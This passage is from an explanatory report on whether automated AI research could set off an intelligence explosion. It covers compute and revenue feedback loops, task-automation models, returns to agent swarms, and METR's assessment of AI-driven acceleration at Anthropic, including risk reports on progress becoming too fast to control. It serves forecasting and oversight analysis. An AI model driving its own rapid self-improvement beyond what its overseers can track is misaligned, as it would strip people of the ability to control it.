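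More compute would be unusually valuable at that point, because doubling *T* would quadruple *C*, adding 9 points on the ECI instead of 4.5. A laboratory with a backlog of algorithms could see very fast progress whenever new chips arrived. However, the units of *A* and *T* are arbitrary, so the model can't be used to tell how close today's laboratories are to the stall.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply to this argument. Perhaps researchers found methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. Researchers have little reason to look for methods that need more compute than they will ever have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that make better use of the training runs they could still do, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction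 of research follows incentives.

An economist might expect the reply to be partly right, since incentives clearly shape research. But academics with small budgets did research throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and efficiency at small scale still improved less than a hundredfold in eleven years. This is weak evidence about what a determined effort could find, because many of those academics were testing ideas meant for larger models.

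### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Compute growth could slow well before it stops. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the Jones equation with experimental compute in place of research labour. In the long run, efficiency then grows *r* times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate,

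growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute,

where *γ* here stands for the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. The 1 in the bracket is the direct effect of larger training runs, and the *r* is the effect of better algorithms. If *γ* and *r* are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check whether *γ* is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a slope of about 0.45. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how well each model's size matched its training data removed only some of the flattening.

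The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth continues at about the past rate until around 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If the flattening for large models is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

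These dates assume that horizons double every seven months. Since 2024 they have doubled about twice as fast, and at that pace models could pass some of the milestones before the projected slowdown begins. The proportionality between compute and horizons is a more lasting result than the dates.

The forecast can't count as evidence against an intelligence explosion, since Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumptions rule out one driven by software alone. They also tested a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers in this version follows its own steady trend, whereas AI researchers would multiply as algorithms improved. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder slowdown for related reasons. It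 predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend "somewhat", that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss, and that AI research would be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours.

Automated researchers would change the size of the effect but might not remove it. According to Davidson's calculation, described earlier, an AI workforce makes efficiency grow *r*/(1 − *r*) times as fast as compute when *r* is below 1. That can be much faster than before, but efficiency growth remains proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth eventually halves efficiency growth. Acceleration can continue without compute growth only if *r* is above 1 and the new algorithms don't need larger models to be useful.

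### Chips designed and built by AI

So far compute has followed a path set from outside, but more capable AI could also increase its supply. For this to make the ECI accelerate, compute would have to grow faster than exponentially. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, training compute must grow 3.3-fold in a year for the ECI to rise by 15 points, 7-fold the next year for it to rise by 20, and 16-fold the year after for it to rise by 25.

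Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes one feedback loop through software and two through hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chip-printing machines), so the same number of factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips, eventually doing everything from mining raw materials to running the factories.

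The authors expect AI to automate software research first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data and observe their own staff doing the work. Chip research is harder to automate because it requires physical experiments and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. They expect chip production to come last because it needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed slowly in robotics.

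Depending on which loops it takes to make progress accelerate, they describe three kinds of intelligence explosion.

| Kind of explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay in the loops |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a new model: about three months |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips: many months |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Building new chip factories: years |

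The slower loops have better returns. Forethought roughly estimates a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration on its own and an 80% chance for chip production, compared with 50% for software. The production estimate is based on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That puts the loop at the threshold for sustained acceleration, and any improvement in the robots' design would push it above. Scarce raw materials would lower the returns, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

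A feedback loop with a long delay can still accelerate, but less can happen in a few years. A loop that takes three months per round can complete eight rounds in two years, while one that requires a new factory may not complete its first. Better chip designs would spread faster than new factories. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the capacity in use at the end of any year will be less than a year old, so an improved design could make up most of it soon after reaching the production lines. This depends on rapid growth, so a slowdown in production would also slow the spread of better designs.

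Forethought considers it fairly plausible that the two faster loops are too weak to drive an explosion, even together. A full-stack explosion would then start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, held back by the time it takes to build things, and might later reach doubling times of months. Forethought also describes a bumpier path in which software progress accelerates, runs out after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops slowly take over. A thousandfold gain is 45 ECI points by the earlier conversion, or three years of progress at the recent pace, so people living through it could easily mistake the first burst for the whole explosion.

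### Revenue that buys more compute

Better models can lead to more compute even without robots. If the models bring in more revenue, companies can buy more chips right away. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback loop is clearly operating already. It doesn't run through algorithms, so it could in principle sustain an acceleration even if algorithmic progress stopped.

Revenue growth gives a rough estimate of this path's strength. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic's has grown faster. At 15 ECI points a year, effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each 1% increase in effective compute raised revenue by about ln 3 / ln 10 ≈ 0.48%. Assuming that purchases of training compute rise in proportion to revenue, this path has a strength of 0.48, about half of what it would need to sustain acceleration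 alone. For a company whose revenue grew tenfold a year, the same calculation would give a strength of 1.

The true figure could be lower, because revenue also grows as more customers discover existing products. It is also unclear how closely spending follows revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as revenue. Investors can fund a compute build-up years before the revenue arrives, but they can also stop funding it.

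### How the loops combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output leads to more spending on research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

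Software and chip progress can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, and 1% better chips speed up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Growth in each field would slow down by itself, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, additions to each speed up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, and growth accelerates. This 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue in the condition from Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, which also covers fields whose effects aren't symmetric.

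In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks (tasks that AI can't yet do) if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer account of the same work in World Commerce Review, attributes the explosive growth to the accumulable labour described earlier. Once investment can buy AI workers as well as machines, new feedback loops start in many places at once.

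The six-year figure is not a forecast. The simulation starts from fully automated software research, which no company has, and an infinite output can only mean that growth becomes very fast before something outside the model limits it. The result is still informative about the narrower question of compute. Even if software alone falls short of the threshold, AI progress as a whole could still accelerate.

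### Power, capital and national income

The hardware and revenue loops both need someone to build and pay for data centres. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. Public opposition may be another. They cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Anything that delays the release of new models also delays the revenue that would pay for the next ones.

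Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before energy on Earth ran out. But power limits how quickly companies can connect new data centres, and this would matter most to an intelligence explosion that depended on compute growing by a larger factor each year than the year before.

National income sets a firmer limit, which spending on compute would reach soon at recent growth rates. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, increasing compute 4.5-fold a year requires spending to grow 3.2-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. At 3.2-fold growth a year, that spending would exceed 1% of current US output (about $30 trillion a year) in 2028 and all of it in 2032. Basil Halperin, an economist on both papers, describes this problem as one where we "run out of GDP".

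Spending would level off long before then. Once it reached the largest share of income that investors would accept, it could grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 2% a year and chips kept improving at the same rate as before, compute would add about 2.4 ECI points a year instead of 9.8. To get back to 9.8 at the same share of income, the economy would have to triple every year, or chip performance per dollar would have to grow 4.4-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold.

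## How much research labour does a more capable AI supply?

The Jones model measures AI research labour only by the number of copies, but a more capable AI can also work faster, do better work, or take over tasks that earlier systems couldn't do. A model that treats these contributions as interchangeable can give a badly wrong estimate of how much labour an automated laboratory would have.

### Copies, speed and quality

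Forethought's definition of full automation multiplies 30 copies by 30 times the speed to get 900 times the labour. But 30 copies are as useful as a 30-fold speedup only if the work divides into independent parts. If a project has 30 steps and each depends on the one before, a system that thinks 30 times as fast finishes in a thirtieth of the time, while 30 copies at normal speed take as long as one.

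An improvement in quality is harder to express as a number of extra copies. Suppose one AI researcher has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If ten work on it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten follow the same line of reasoning, the chance is still 10%. If the problem is beyond their ability, even a million copies will fail. Counting copies therefore overstates the labour of agents that duplicate each other's work, and understates the labour of a researcher who can solve problems that the others can't.

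*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, gives an example of the second error. The Jones model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

One way to account for quality is to convert it into an equivalent number of copies. If tripling the staff makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and so does replacing the original staff with the same number of slightly better researchers, the better researchers count as three times the labour. This works within the human range, where a laboratory could in principle observe both effects. Beyond that range, the modeller has to assume that each further step in ability brings the same speed-up. The speed-up could be larger, because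 a superhuman researcher might easily find ideas that no earlier researcher could, or smaller, if progress already depended mainly on experiments.

Duplication could also get worse as the workforce grows. In the Jones model, λ is constant, so ten times the labour gives the same proportional speed-up whether the laboratory starts with a hundred researchers or a hundred million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in conventional models, a field can use any amount of research effort at once. The paper still predicts that automated research will lead to a technological explosion, but argues that forecasting the timing also requires knowing how quickly technology improves the ability to use growing amounts of effort in parallel.

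### How unfinished automation limits the pace

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which people spend five writing code and five deciding what to test and interpreting the results. They can't do the second part until the code is ready. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 weeks. Even if AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes five weeks, so the pace can at most double. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The limit is a tenfold speed-up if people keep 10% of the work, and a hundredfold speed-up if they keep 1%.

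This is a strong argument against inferring an explosion from a huge speed-up on some tasks, but the limit rises whenever AI takes over another task. The assumption that tasks happen in strict sequence is also extreme. People who no longer write code might supervise several projects at once, or run many small tests instead of one carefully chosen one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth model) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

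### A model with separate tasks

Tadepalli uses a model with the same three ingredients to derive a condition for a software-driven explosion, in which human staff and chips stay fixed.

1. AI research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share *α*, which Tadepalli calls capability.
2. Efficiency is the amount of work that AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks within its reach. Multiplying efficiency by the fixed stock of chips gives the total AI labour *X*, measured in equivalent human researchers.
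3. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 in the main version.
4. The laboratory divides its human staff *L* and its AI labour between the tasks in the way that produces the most research.
5. That research improves AI technology according to the Jones equation, and better technology raises both capability and efficiency.

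Two ceilings limit the amount of research. It cannot exceed the total labour supply, *L* + *X*, and even with unlimited AI labour it cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0, the second ceiling is *L*/(1 − *α*), which is Amdahl's law again. A σ of 0.61 weakens the bottleneck, so automating half of the tasks allows up to 5.9 times as much research instead of twice as much. The table shows the amount of research, calculated from Tadepalli's formula, as a multiple of what the human staff would do alone.

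| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human staff | 10 times human staff | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 315 | 367 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

More AI labour adds little if AI can do too few of the tasks, and widening its abilities adds little if there isn't enough AI labour. In the top row, AI labour soon stops helping because people can't keep up with the other half of the tasks. In the column for ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the laboratory has only eleven times the labour of its human staff to spread across the tasks.

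The same holds for growth over time. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the remaining human tasks hold back progress. If only capability does, the laboratory spreads a nearly fixed population of AI researchers over more and more tasks, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. An explosion therefore needs both of the following ratios to be above 1:

- **Efficiency returns:** growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort
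- **Capability returns:** rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The efficiency returns are the *r* of earlier sections, applied to the cost of running AI researchers rather than the cost of training them. The second condition is new and replaces the assumption of full automation, because the share of work that only humans can do keeps shrinking in this model but never reaches zero. An explosion can therefore begin while people still do part of the work, if their share shrinks fast enough.

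### Do recent trends meet both conditions?

For the first ratio, Tadepalli puts the growth rate of efficiency at 0.92 a year (a 2.5-fold increase) and the growth rate of research staff at 0.86 (a 2.4-fold increase). The efficiency returns are then 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold.

The second ratio is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to the horizon and none longer, and that the share of work in longer tasks falls by a fixed proportion each time the length doubles. From 96 METR tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to training compute. The capability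 returns come to 3.45.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values for them 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. The efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws and the capability returns in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, and those draws end in an explosion. In another 37%, only the capability returns exceeded 1.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose and should not be read as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency, which had the lower returns in 80% of draws, is the more likely bottleneck. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85%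 of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency returns is close to 1 in large part because of how he averaged his sources. He gave half of the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models, which alone would give returns of 1.36. He gave a sixth to the part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale, which alone would give 0.1. The price data also start later than the staff data, in April 2024 rather than late 2022. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort would lower the returns to 0.8.

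The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the estimate of how work divides between short and long tasks rests on those 15. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. The longest task took 18.5 hours, so the sample includes no months-long research projects. The fitted curve implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon could already do about 88% of all AI research work, which seems far too high. If long projects make up more of the work than the curve implies, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which real research often lacks.

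The model leaves out most of the potential value of superhuman quality. An AI system that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as doing more work on that task, so the problem with Radford and the students recurs on a smaller scale. Tadepalli acknowledges this limitation.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

A large speed-up in coding can lead to a much smaller speed-up in research as a whole. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa estimated the effect on a researcher's total output. The note gives his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

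He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, total output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The increase stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. At 0.5, researchers need more of everything else to make use of extra code, so they shift much of their time from coding to other work. To yield eight times the code, AI must then have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. At 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, so each hour need only be 4.8 times as productive.

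Kwa also concludes from these figures that code and other research work are not strict complements, contrary to the strict bottleneck argument. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, instantaneous coding would double the output of both, and researchers would have no reason to write eight times as much code. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

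The second assumption is doubtful. AI may speed up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI systems may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for both problems lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, such as a tool Kwa describes for diagramming a project's tasks, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. He settles on an estimate of about 2.5. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, his original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

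AI progress speeds up by less than research labour does, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of progress rises with labour to the power 0.55. Producing eight times as much code, which is equivalent to 2.8 times the labour, would then make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. On the same assumptions, doubling code output again would make progress about 21% faster.

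### Agents that take the easy gains first

Kwa's calculation treats AI as a tool that makes people more productive. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider agents that look for improvements on their own. The improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only those below a certain height but picks them faster. The share of apples left on the tree is

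*h* · e^(−*pH* − *qG*) + (1 − *h*) · e^(−*pH*),

where *h* is the share within the agent's reach, *H* and *G* are the amounts of human and agent effort, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which people and agents find apples.

Suppose that an agent can reach 60% of the apples, and that the picking rates are *p* = 0.3 per month for a person and *q* = 1 per month for an agent. After one month, an agent working alone has left 62% of the apples and a person working alone has left 74%. They are about level after three months. After six, the person has left 17%, but the agent still has about 40% left because it cannot reach the rest. An agent can therefore be worth as much as a person for a while, but adding a second agent helps less than adding a second person, because both agents reach the same branches. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that the agents of early 2026 could find improvements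 worth between a week and a month of professional work before they stalled.

Their examples fit this picture. Volunteers in a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun have cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human idea, a new training procedure called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. In a similar project by Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found around 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. These results date from early 2026 or before, and the model implies that newer agents would reach higher branches.

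In this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress and then a stall. Frequent releases would blend these bursts into steadier progress. Progress sustains itself without human help only if each generation improves its successor by more than its predecessor improved it, which depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities. If most improvements are much harder than that, the agents stall however many of them a company runs. The model assumes that agents' discoveries never bring other improvements within reach. In practice, one discovery often leads to another, which would delay the stall.

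In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert similarly argues that models will become central to AI development but that friction will weaken the feedback in each cycle. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. Managing agents also creates friction. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem.

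He predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential". A straight line on the ECI means exponential growth in effective compute, so his forecast is compatible with the present pace continuing. His mechanisms explain why AI labour might be worth less than its quantity suggests, but he doesn't estimate how much less. Management would also matter less if agents could organise themselves.

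### Do large numbers of agents solve harder problems?

Naam's article on parallel agents compares the assumptions behind forecasts of an explosion with experimental results. In Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam reports that Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect, with a doubling of research labour making software progress 2.6 times as fast. But the clearest experiments with larger teams suggest that returns on hard problems are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the team adds the same amount as the one before.

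Suppose a laboratory's monthly research output equals the number of times its workforce has doubled from a single agent. A thousand agents then produce about 10 units of research a month, two thousand produce about 11 and four thousand about 12. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, but research output rises by only 10%, then 9%, then 8%. If each doubling of efficiency takes even 20% more research than the last, it also takes longer than the last, and the loop slows down from the start.

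Naam accepts that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* suggests that such improvements may already be happening. Earlier attempts at cooperation used rigid roles and hierarchies, but OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to pursue goals together. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Experiments on agents that weren't trained to cooperate may therefore be a poor guide to how well agents trained this way work together.

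Naam replies that the number of agents OpenAI ran doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. Running the same models on the same problem in groups of 100 and 1,000 would help measure their contribution. Training agents to cooperate may not remove duplication, since the article also warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI could suddenly go from assisting researchers to surpassing them, because it did so in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Navier–Stokes result followed a year later. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also expects AI to automate AI research as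 it has mathematics, and expects much faster gains within a year or two.

Patel concedes that AI has made more progress in the parts of mathematics that are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples, than in inventing new theories. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians care about conjectures largely for the understanding they bring, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. Patiently trying huge numbers of combinations, with knowledge of every neighbouring field, could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He gives the example of the transformer. Several researchers had seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism, before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

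The analogy holds only partly for verification. A computer can check a formal proof, and a correct proof stays correct. A training run also produces a score, and for a narrow goal such as faster code, the score is nearly as good as a proof. But a change that lowers error in a small model may not improve a large one, and a better score may not mean that people find the model more useful. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks is much smaller at small scale, so an agent that discovered the design in a small test might not have recognised its importance.

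Cost is the larger difference. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, Patel observes that AI surpassed the best people within a few years wherever developers could check answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. Checking an attempted proof takes little computing. Each round of practice at AI research requires an experiment, and experiments vary enormously in price. Karpathy's agent needed about five minutes on one chip to test each change. If a chip costs $3 an hour, each test costs 25 cents, and a laboratory could afford millions of them. A $5 million experiment costs as much as 20 million of these tests.

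The analogy is therefore strongest for work that researchers can test in minutes, such as faster code, better prompts and small changes to training. A sudden jump in AI's ability at such work is plausible and could greatly increase research output. An automated researcher working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, according to the same passage. But for ideas whose value is apparent only in large models, it would spend most of that extra time waiting for results, unless it had learned to judge an idea well before testing it. Mathematics is a weaker guide to whether AI would learn this, because a system that can easily check its attempts can succeed even if most of them are wrong.

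## Has AI already made progress accelerate?

The public record shows one clear acceleration. The ECI score of the best models has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from roughly 8 before. Reasoning models probably caused this change, rather than AI systems doing research, and a single increase in the rate of progress is not evidence that the rate keeps rising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes progress is now speeding up further, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise a steady rate of progress.

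The result can depend on how analysts select and date the models. Suppose that capability rises steadily by 12 points a year and that a company switches from yearly to monthly releases. On average, its best available model then lags its research by two weeks instead of six months. The switch adds about 5.5 points to a daily graph of the best available score, even though research has not sped up. To address this, Epoch AI also tested a version of the data that connects releases with sloping lines. It fitted eight curves, including a straight line, to this and three other versions, and reports that its main conclusions hold in all four.

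Released models are also an incomplete record of AI progress, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. If those models are speeding up research, the effect will appear inside the company first.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published its assessment on 5 November. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and two of its researchers helped collect and analyse the data.

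METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR describes this as about two years of historical progress in one year, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The system card (technical documentation) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

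Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only statistical uncertainty in the scores and not the possibility that the scores are a poor measure of capability.

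METR gives three reasons it could be overestimating the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes of Anthropic's research progress other than AI. AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. And Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20% faster than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x. But the estimate could be too low if the latest automation has sped up research in ways that the scores don't yet reflect.

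The finding is more persuasive because METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the extra progress must come from better algorithms, data and training methods, which can be grouped together as software. By the earlier estimate, software supplied about 42% of progress and training compute 58%. If compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress doubled, software progress must have sped up by a factor of (2 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 3.4.

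METR estimates that AI is responsible for around 80% of the present acceleration, though it calls this number very uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times, rather than twice, as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's range, keeping the 80% and the 58% fixed.

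| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI's contribution | Speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The case for AI as the main cause rests partly on ruling out other causes. With training compute ruled out, the remaining candidates include AI assistance, more staff, more experimental compute and human discoveries unrelated to AI. METR had data on several of these, and also had surveys and interviews that it considers consistent with AI use doubling the pace of progress. It was told that AI currently helps mainly by assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

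The timing makes the cause harder to identify. The acceleration began in October 2025, when models could do much less research than they can now. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, the mix of causes changed during the acceleration, and a single comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 combines their effects.

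Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

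Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

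The redactions are a bigger problem for the estimate of AI's share than for the estimate of the acceleration. Once Anthropic releases later models, anyone will be able to compare them roughly with the reported trend. The 80% figure can't be tested this way, because nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's own assessments were more cautious. Its periodic Risk Reports include a section on the danger that automated research could make AI progress too fast to control. In May 2026, METR reviewed this section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's survey of model use had a small sample and coarse questions, and the argument did not account for the possibility of research accelerating a great deal before AI automated all of it.

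According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. These tests can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not how far the model has exceeded it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

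METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Part of the apparent disagreement arises because Anthropic compared research with and without AI assistance, while METR's headline figure compares the present pace with an earlier one. A doubling of the pace, 80% of it due to AI, is a speed-up of 1.7 by Anthropic's comparison, which is also below 2. However, METR's criticism doesn't rest only on its comparison with an earlier pace, since it had also seen the private version and other internal data.

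McCandlish promised a further report from Anthropic on how fast it is progressing and where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI performs. Its R&D Automation Index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. The share of work at AL4 or above rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

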